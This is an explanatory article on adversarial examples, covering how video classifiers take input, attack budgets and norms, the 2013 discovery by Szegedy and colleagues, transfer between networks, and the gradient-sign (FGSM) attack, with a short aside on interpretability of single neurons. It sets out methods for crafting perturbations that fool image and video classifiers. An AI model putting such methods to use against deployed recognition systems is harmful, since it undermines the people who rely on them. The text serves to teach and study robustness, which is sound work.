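# Adversarial examples in video models: from the first findings on images to attacks and defences on video

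## How a video becomes an input, and what counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers first found adversarial examples for neural networks using photographs. They added a pattern too faint for a person to see, and the network gave the photograph a wrong label with high confidence. Video networks have the same weakness, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists video classification among the fields where researchers have demonstrated it.

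Most work on video concerns action recognition, in which a model receives a few seconds of film and picks one label, such as "juggling balls" or "ironing", from a fixed list. Some researchers attack these models because they expect real attackers to do so, and others because an attack is a good way to look for rare faults. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) support the second reason by calculating that a tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a fault that occurs one time in a billion. Someone who searches for the fault deliberately may find it quickly.

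### From pixels to a label, and back again

A classifier is a function that takes an array of numbers x and returns one score for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the raw scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training also needs a single number, the loss, to measure how bad an answer is. The usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label y, L = −log p(y). The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and rises to 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss over many labelled examples by adjusting the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output. The training program uses backpropagation to find which way to adjust them. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards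 through the layers, using the chain rule to compute how fast the loss changes with each weight.

An attacker, who changes the pixels instead of the weights, can run the same calculation used in training and carry it one step further back, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, an array of the same shape as the input. If its entry for one pixel value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

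### A clip in numbers

A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks, is thus an array of 150,528 numbers. The input to a video model is a clip, a short stack of frames, stored as an array with four dimensions: frames, height, width and colour. Sixteen frames at 112 by 112 pixels make 602,112 numbers, and thirty-two frames at 224 by 224 make 4,816,896. The perturbation, the change the attacker adds, is an array of the same shape. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) defines it as the adversarial video minus the clean one.

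A clip is usually much shorter than the video it comes from. Videos in UCF101, the most common dataset in the early attack papers, run at 25 frames per second and last 7.21 seconds on average, or about 180 frames, so a clip of sixteen consecutive frames covers 0.64 seconds. To cover more of a video, models score several clips from it and average the scores. They also shrink and crop the frames before scoring them. An attacker who has computed a perturbation on one small, cropped clip therefore still has to turn it into an altered video file that a person could watch, and an attack that works on one clip may not work on the whole video.

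Three datasets are common in this literature. Soomro, Zamir and Shah released *UCF101* in 2012, with 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 kinds of action at 320 by 240 pixels. HMDB51, from 2011, is smaller, with 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films, YouTube and other websites. Both are less varied than one would expect from the number of clips. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* that the UCF101 clips come from only about 2,500 distinct videos, and that seven of the clips come from one video of the same person brushing their hair. Their own dataset, now usually called Kinetics-400, has 306,245 clips of around ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. It covers 400 actions, with at least 400 clips for each.

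Kinetics-400 has shrunk since its release, however. Kay and colleagues published it as a list of web links, and some of the videos have presumably gone offline. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues report in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (2020) that by October 2020 the smallest class was down to 303 clips. Their average of 683 clips per class puts the total near 273,000. Two papers that report results on Kinetics-400 may therefore have used slightly different videos.

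### How models combine frames

The simplest video model is an image classifier that labels each frame separately and averages the results. This works surprisingly well, but averaging discards the order of the frames. Carreira and Zisserman note in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017) that such a model cannot tell a door opening from a door closing. A recurrent network can use this order because it takes the features of each frame in turn and updates an internal state. In *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014), Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops. Their model predicts a label at each of 16 frames and averages the probabilities.

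A second family of video networks uses filters that span time as well as space. An ordinary convolutional network slides small two-dimensional filters over an image. If it receives a stack of frames, its first layer merges them into one flat map and loses their order in time. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, used 3 by 3 by 3 filters, which also slide through time and return a volume instead of a flat map. Their network, C3D, takes the 16-frame clips of 112 by 112 pixels counted above. Carreira and Zisserman made the three-dimensional filters of their network, I3D, from those of an image network. They copied each N by N filter N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N, so that a still image, repeated as a motionless video, produces the same response as in the original network. I3D therefore starts training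 on video as something close to a good image classifier.

Two-stream models use a separate network for motion, which they represent as optical flow. Optical flow estimates how far each pixel moves between one frame and the next. In *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) fed single frames to one network and a stack of flow fields to another, then combined their scores, in the simplest version by averaging them. Each flow field has a horizontal and a vertical part, so a stack of ten gives the motion network 20 input channels. I3D also has a two-stream version, which reached 74.2% accuracy in Carreira and Zisserman's comparison on Kinetics, against 65.6% for the older two-stream design and 63.3% for the LSTM.

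Optical flow makes the input gradient harder for an attacker to compute, because the usual flow algorithms are separate programs and backpropagation cannot easily pass through them to the pixels. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, avoided this problem by using FlowNet2, a differentiable neural network that estimates flow. Every frame except the first and last then receives two contributions to its gradient, because it is used to compute two flow fields, one with the previous frame and one with the next.

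The newest of these designs is the video transformer. In TimeSformer, which Bertasius, Wang and Torresani introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (2021), the standard input is eight frames of 224 by 224 pixels, or 1,204,224 entries. The model cuts each frame into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns every patch into a vector with a marker for its place and time, and then applies attention: for each patch it computes how strongly every other patch bears on it, and mixes in their information in that proportion. Comparing each patch with the whole clip takes 1,569 comparisons. The preferred version of TimeSformer first compares a patch with the same spot in the other frames, then with the rest of its own frame, and needs only 206. (Video-language models, which answer questions about a film in words, typically put an encoder of this general kind in front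 of a language model.)

Bertasius and colleagues also tried removing the comparisons across time. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.9% on Kinetics-400, but from 59.5% to 36.6% on Something-Something-V2, a dataset where the order of events matters more. A model can do well on Kinetics-400 almost entirely from what single frames look like, so attacks reported on that dataset may fool the model without disturbing motion.

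### The terms of an attack

A claim that a model is easy or hard to fool means little unless we know what the attacker was trying to do and under what limits. Carlini and colleagues sort these conditions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these conditions as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C is the classifier, x_adv is the adversarial input, y is the true label and y* is the attacker's chosen label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one.

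The main limit on what an attacker can do is the budget, ε (epsilon), which is the maximum size of the perturbation δ. There are two common ways to measure this size.

- The max norm is the largest single entry, max |δ_i|. A max-norm budget lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than ε.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(Σ δ_i²). It limits the total and lets the attacker spend it unevenly.

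The max norm and the L2 norm can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Brightness in a video file usually runs from 0 to 255. Changing one entry of a 602,112-entry clip by 100 levels gives 100 in both norms. Changing every entry by one level gives a max norm of 1 but an L2 norm of about 776.

An L2 budget does not carry over from images to clips, because the L2 norm of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of entries. Changing every entry by one brightness level gives an L2 norm of 388 on a 224 by 224 image and 2,195 on 32 frames of that size. A max-norm budget keeps the same meaning for each pixel. For attacks on UCF101, Lo's tutorial *Adversarial Attacks & Defenses in Video* (2021) lists a max-norm budget of 4/255, which is four brightness levels, and an L2 budget of 160. The 160 is presumably on the 0-to-255 scale, where spreading it evenly over 602,112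 entries changes each by about a fifth of a level. Scales need checking because some models rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1, where the same ε is half as large a change in brightness.

What an attacker knows depends mainly on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, they have neither, but they may be able to submit videos and see the model's outputs, or make an adversarial example on a different model and hope it also works on this one. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

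Papers on video mostly measure an attack by its fooling rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong. The rate depends on which videos are counted. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 clean videos correctly, but only 7 under attack. The attack has fooled it on 90% of the videos it had right. Over all 100 videos, the model is wrong on 93%, but it had already misclassified 30 of them without any attack. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) leaves out the videos that its model misclassified before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies.

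### Why a still frame cannot settle what a viewer will notice

The budget is meant to keep the change too small to matter to a person. The assumption that it does so is already rough for photographs, and video adds another difficulty because neither norm depends on the order of the frames. Shuffling a perturbation's frames leaves its largest entry and its sum of squares unchanged.

Two perturbations can have the same norms but look different when the video plays. Suppose a video shows a plain grey wall and the max-norm budget is four levels. One perturbation adds four levels to every pixel in every frame, while another adds four in the odd frames and subtracts four in the even ones. Their max norms are equal, as are their L2 norms, and any single frame still looks like a grey wall with either one. On playback, the first makes the wall slightly lighter, while the second makes its brightness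 jump by eight levels, twice the budget, at every change of frame.

Ordinary attacks can add a different pattern to every frame of a clip, as an iterative gradient-based attack does in the experiments of *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). The budget does not require the patterns in consecutive frames to be similar. Viewers may not notice the changing noise in a busy scene, but it could appear as a shimmer over a still background.

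Pony and colleagues measured a perturbation's thickness and roughness separately. Thickness is its average size, and roughness is the average difference between its successive frames, both as a percentage of the full pixel range. Their attack adds a single colour offset to each whole frame, so they choose only 270 numbers for a 90-frame clip that has more than 13 million entries. They made two such perturbations for one video of a juggler, and both fooled I3D. The first, made as thin as possible, had a thickness of 2.97% and a roughness of 4.84%. The second, made as smooth as possible, had a thickness of 7.45% and a roughness of 2.20%. They found the second less noticeable, although it was two and a half times as thick.

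This is their own judgement of a single video, chosen because it was hard to attack, and a tint over the whole frame differs from fine pixel noise. Still, it shows that the smaller perturbation is not always better hidden. Norm budgets remain useful for testing models. Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model which fails under them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

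Researchers disagree about whether a perturbation is harder to see when it is confined to a few frames or spread over many. Wei and colleagues try to change as few frames as possible, partly because they expect the result to be harder to see, and use a norm that favours this (the L2,1 norm, the sum of each frame's L2 norm). Pony and colleagues avoid such sparse perturbations because they think a pattern in only a few frames looks unnatural and catches the eye. By their two measures, an offset of size a in one frame out of 40 has a thickness of a/40 and a roughness of a/20, since it has to appear and disappear again. The same offset in all 40 frames has a thickness of a and no roughness. To find out which offset viewers would notice first, one would have to show them the videos.

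## The 2013 discovery that tiny changes fool neural networks

Researchers discovered adversarial examples for deep image networks while trying to find out what the networks had learned. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), Christian Szegedy and his co-workers searched for the smallest change to a picture that would switch its label. They expected to see a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible. They reported this in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), along with a separate claim about what single units in a network mean. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) later made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

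### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

By 2013, people had been deliberately fooling classifiers for a decade. Biggio and Roli date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a linear filter. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer can often get past it by changing only a few of the words with the most weight. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the files.

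That attack suited linear classifiers, however. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, instead followed the gradient of the classifier's score, which works for any classifier with a differentiable score. Their PDF detectors counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can). The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had only 100 sample files and trained a substitute classifier on them. The plain gradient attack worked less well on neural networks, because their score was almost flat for many malicious files and the gradient gave little indication of which keywords to add. The attack then needed an extra term that made each file more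 like known harmless ones.

So gradient attacks and their transfer to another model both predate the work on deep image networks. Not everyone knew of the earlier work. In November 2014 the statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the Szegedy paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, and suggested in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) that someone try the same thing on a support vector machine.

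### Searching for the smallest change

Let x be an image whose m pixel values run from 0 to 1, f(x) the label the network gives it, and l a different label that the attacker has chosen. Szegedy and colleagues look for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The condition on the label makes the attack targeted, and the condition on the range keeps x + r a valid image.

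The label condition is awkward for an optimiser. A label stays the same over a stretch of small changes and then jumps, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss uses l in place of the true label, so it falls smoothly as the network becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The constant c sets the penalty for changing the image. In a simplified example, the attacker has only three options, and the network picks l whenever it gives l a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.69.

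| Option | Size | Loss | Total at c = 0.2 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |
| Small change | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | **1.6** | 6.6 |
| Large change | 2 | 0.1 | **0.5** | 2.1 | 12.1 |

When c is small, the optimiser produces a larger change than is needed to fool the network. When c is too large, it leaves the image unchanged. The most useful value is the largest c at which the attack still works, because it gives the smallest change. The attacker finds it by trying one value after another (a line search). Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the "minimum c", which is presumably a slip, since c multiplies the size term.

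Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, describe a version of the search where the constant multiplies the loss instead, so the goal is to find the smallest value that works. They start with a tiny constant and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest value known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, until it is narrow enough. Each new attempt starts from the last successful perturbation, which saves time.

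An optimiser called L-BFGS has to solve the whole minimisation again for each value of the constant. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature, which is how the slope changes, so it can choose better steps. Storing the full curvature for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take a table of more than 22 billion entries. L-BFGS instead estimates it from a short record of its latest steps and how the gradient changed at each (Tabacof and Valle kept 15). The box-constrained version that both groups used also keeps every pixel within its range.

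This procedure would find the smallest change that fools the network if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. But a neural network's loss has many dips, and the optimiser may settle in one that isn't the lowest. The distortions in the paper are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. They picked the photographs at random, and in the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich, *Struthio camelus*". The distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 on a brightness scale of 255. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change, √(Σ r_i² / m), where r_i is the change to each of the m pixel values. This is the L2 norm divided by √m, which makes images of different sizes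 comparable.

They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned, without labels, from some 10 million images taken from YouTube. They trained a classifier on top of its last layer to detect whether a picture showed a car, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier labelled them as not showing one. Although QuocNet's training images came from videos, it took in one still image at a time, so this was not an attack on a video model.

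Most of the measurements come from MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits. The changes had to be larger here, around 0.06 for the ordinary networks, but the search found a change that worked for every network and every digit. Random noise was far less effective. Accuracy on the adversarial digits was zero, even though they were easy to read, while a network still got 51% right when the experimenters added so much noise that a person could hardly read the digits.

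### Transfer to other networks

An attack made for one classifier might only exploit an accident of its training. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on MNIST, made adversarial digits for each, and tested those digits on the other five. Three of the classifiers were linear, with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The last put a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by compressing an image and reconstructing it. The table gives error rates for four of the six as targets. It omits the linear classifiers with the medium and strong penalties because they already misclassified about 9% and 20% of clean test digits.

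| Digits altered to fool | Distortion | Error: linear, weak penalty | Error: 100-unit network | Error: 200-unit network | Error: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0.10 | 87.1% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
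| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random noise | 0.30 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Adversarial digits made for one model can fool others, but how often they do so varies widely. Digits made for the linear classifier with the strong penalty fool the other models most often. They also have the largest distortion, more than twice that of the digits made for the 100-unit network. The size of the distortion alone does not explain their effect, since they cause 48.1% errors in the 100-unit network, while random noise twice as large causes only 5%. Some of the small perturbations barely transfer, such as those made for the linear classifier with the weak penalty, which raise the 100-unit network's error to only 2%.

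All six models had been trained on the same images, so the shared weakness could still have come from the data. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained two networks with two layers of 100 units, one on each half, and a third network with layers of 123 and 456 units on the first half. This time they altered test images, which none of the networks had trained on.

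Digits altered just enough to fool the first network, with a distortion of about 0.06, gave the network trained on the other half an error rate of 5.9%. The effect was small, since that network misread 2.1% of clean digits and 2.4% of digits with random noise of the same size. Stretching each perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. (The reported amplification is 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two-thirds.) In the other pairings across the two halves, stretched perturbations caused error rates between 22% and 50%.

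The jump from 5.9% to 43% probably arises because the search for a minimal adversarial example stops as soon as the image crosses the border between two labels. Another network whose border lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. Pushing the image further in the same direction takes it across both borders. Biggio and colleagues had given a similar reason for not looking for minimal changes. They pointed out that a defender can easily stop an example that only just crosses the border by moving the classifier's threshold a little, so a sensible attacker aims for an example that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

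Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", but their evidence for transfer comes entirely from small networks that classify digits, and they report no such test for AlexNet. They also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data, with encouraging first results on MNIST.

### How far a small change can grow

How can a change of a level or two in the pixels turn into a different answer at the output? Szegedy and colleagues looked at how much each layer can magnify a change. If φ_k is what layer k computes, its Lipschitz constant L_k is the smallest number for which

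‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k ‖r‖

holds for every input x and every change r. A layer with a constant of 3 can at most triple the size of a change. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The steps that usually follow do not stretch anything further. Setting negative values to zero can only bring two numbers closer together or leave their distance alone, and taking the maximum over a small patch cannot increase the size of a change either. A change that passes through the whole network can therefore grow by at most the product of the layers' constants.

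The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its fully connected layers. Their product is 792,792.

A number this large does not mean that AlexNet is easy to fool. A change to an image would be amplified that much only if it pointed in the direction the first layer stretches most, came out pointing in the direction the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers. Nothing guarantees that any change to a real image does this. Shalizi found the analysis unpersuasive for a related reason, which is that a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, while an adversarial example depends on what happens near one particular image.

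If the product L were small, it would guarantee that small perturbations could not change the label. Suppose the score of the winning class leads the next one by 10. A change in the scores with L2 norm s can shrink that lead by at most √2 · s, which happens when the winner falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount. The label is therefore safe as long as √2 · L · ‖r‖ stays below 10. With L = 1, no perturbation with an L2 norm below about 7 could change the label, whatever method the attacker used. With L = 792,792, the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than about 0.000009, too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising large constants during training. They also conceded that the bound does not explain transfer, since it gives no reason why two networks should be unstable in the same directions.

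### Rare, but near every image

A network that correctly labels thousands of unseen photographs seems to have learned something general, yet almost every one of those photographs has a very similar version that the network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that this might be because adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, spread so densely that there is one near virtually every image. The low probability would explain why adversarial examples almost never appear in a test set or turn up in random sampling. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line but take up none of its length. They said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

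The comparison cannot be exact, because the scores of these networks change continuously with the pixels. If a wrong label scores highest by some margin for one image, it also scores highest for every image close enough to that one. Each region of misclassified images therefore has some volume, and the size of that volume is what matters.

Tabacof and Valle tried to measure this. They made 125 adversarial images for OverFeat, another ImageNet classifier, added random noise of increasing strength to each, and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to leave the adversarial region completely, so adversarial images are not isolated points. The original photographs kept their labels even more reliably under the same kind of noise, which fits the guess that random sampling seldom finds the pockets.

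A later experiment suggests how many regions of other classes might surround an image. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found single perturbations that, when added to about 160 different images, made a classifier with 1,000 classes give each image a different label chosen in advance. If a perturbation lands in the region of a random class for each image, it has a 1 in 1,000^n chance of producing all the intended labels for n images, so there must be roughly 1,000^n regions around an image for one such perturbation to exist. For 100 images, that is a 1 followed by 300 zeros. Fort calls this a toy model. It treats the regions around different images as unrelated, and the perturbations were large by the usual standards, so the estimate is weak evidence about the close neighbourhood in which an invisible change has to stay.

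Szegedy soon moved away from the pockets explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which he wrote with Goodfellow and Shlens, proposed a simpler one based on linearity.

### What single units mean

Szegedy and colleagues also studied what the units inside a network represent. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common, such as white flowers. The team did this for units in a high layer, and then for random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all the units in the layer. The images that scored highest on a random direction seemed to belong together just as well. The team concluded that the meaning lies in the space that the units span together, and that individual units are not special.

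Shalizi doubted that anyone could learn much from this. He noted that people are good at finding themes in random collections, so the images for a unit and the images for a random direction might both look meaningful when neither is. The paper did not include a random set of images for comparison.

Even so, many researchers came to think that single units are the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as "not a natural unit for human understanding", and many turned to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of features that are rarely active. In 2026 several groups challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated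 that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, examined what each neuron adds to the output and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

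These findings do not quite contradict the 2013 experiment, which also found that single units looked meaningful, but that random directions looked equally so. A neuron can have one clear job even if other directions do too. But a network can be hard to follow even when each neuron has a clear job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a language model must keep active to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per word or piece of a word in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

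## The gradient-sign method and the linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argue that deep networks are easy to fool because they respond to small changes almost as a weighted sum would. Earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity or overfitting to the training data. The linear classifiers tested in 2013 also had adversarial examples, which hinted at the linear explanation. The explanation also led to an attack that needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search.

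### How tiny changes add up

Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, so they cannot record differences smaller than one brightness level. A classifier should therefore ignore any perturbation that changes each value by less than that. If the image has enough pixels, however, such a perturbation may still change a linear classifier's output.

Suppose a linear model computes the score w·x = Σ w_i x_i, where x is the image and w holds one weight per input. After the attacker adds a perturbation η, the score is

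w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The change, w·η = Σ w_i η_i, is the same for every image. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible without moving any input by more than ε. Each term of the sum involves only one entry of η, so the attacker can choose the entries separately: +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term then equals ε|w_i|. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, the total is

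w·η = ε Σ |w_i| = ε m n

The 2014 paper gives the best perturbation as sign(w), leaving out the factor ε. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) includes it when restating the argument. The max norm of ε sign(w) is ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, provided the weights do not shrink as inputs are added.

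An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.001 and the budget is 4/255, or four brightness levels, changing one input can move the score by only about 0.000016. Changing all of them together can move it by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.36. In a two-class model that turns its score z into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a score of 2.20 gives the right class a probability of 0.90. Lowering that score by 2.36 gives −0.16, which reduces the probability to 0.46 and changes the label.

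Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, the terms mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their variances add, so the typical shift is ε m √n, or about 0.006 here. That is 388 (√150,528) times smaller than the attacker's shift, and it would change the probability of 0.90 by less than a thousandth. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the attack's effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary picture), because the model responds to the faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

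### From weights to gradients

A deep network has no single list of weights that links pixels to score. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the argument would still apply, because engineers design networks that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit, the most common building block, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units have a nearly straight section in the middle of their response curve, which flattens at both ends, and engineers usually tune networks to keep the units in that section.

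If the loss L is nearly linear close to the image x, then

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η

where g is the input gradient. The attacker wants to raise the loss, so the problem is the same as before with g in place of w, and so is the solution:

η = ε · sign(g)

The gradient-sign method, usually called FGSM for "fast gradient sign method", moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under the linear approximation, this raises the loss by ε Σ |g_i|. The attack takes one pass of backpropagation.

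The method uses the sign of the gradient because it limits the perturbation by its max norm. Suppose an input has three pixels with gradients of 2, −0.1 and 0.5, and ε is 0.01. The gradient-sign step is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01), with a predicted rise in the loss of 0.026. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a twentieth the size, because a max-norm budget limits each pixel separately. Under an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, η = ε g/‖g‖₂. A step of the same L2 length would then move the first pixel by 0.017 and the second by less than 0.001, for a predicted rise of 0.036. To aim for a particular wrong label, an attacker computes the gradient of the loss for that label and steps in the opposite direction to lower that loss.

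The paper's best-known illustration is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007, equivalent to one brightness level on the network's input scale, GoogLeNet labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the pattern of signs, which does not look like a gibbon, it labelled the pattern "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

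### What the one-step attack did in 2014

The clearest test uses logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The model is right when its margin, y(w·x + b), is positive, where b is a constant. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so the perturbation that raises the loss most is the one that lowers the margin most. The gradient-sign step finds this perturbation without approximation and lowers every image's margin by ε Σ |w_i|. It adds the same pattern to every 3 and the reverse pattern to every 7, though the pattern has no visible connection with either digit. At ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, so nearly all the digits had a margin smaller than ε Σ |w_i|.

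Goodfellow and colleagues then tried models for which the step is only an approximation. Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
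| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

These budgets are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels out of 255, and changing every pixel by that much gives a root-mean-square distortion about four times that of the smallest changes found for ordinary networks in 2013. The paper justifies the MNIST budget on the grounds that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so a change of a quarter leaves the digit easy to read. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not translate directly into brightness levels. The table therefore shows that one quickly computed step is enough when the budget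 is large, but not that the step finds the smallest change that works.

Two rows test rival explanations. The MP-DBM, a generative model that misreads only 0.88% of clean digits, also failed, which counts against the idea that a model might resist the attack if it also learned what real digits look like. Averaging twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, did not help either, which counts against the idea that the errors come from each network's own quirks and would cancel out in an average. When the attack used the gradient of just one member, the ensemble still got 87.9% of the digits wrong, so the twelve networks must share most of the weakness.

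The RBF (radial basis function) network is an exception, as the linear explanation predicts. Each unit's response fades as an input moves away from a stored template, whereas a linear score keeps growing as an input moves further in the right direction. The attack still caused errors on more than half the digits, but the network's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in this limited sense. They didn't try an attack designed to produce confident mistakes.

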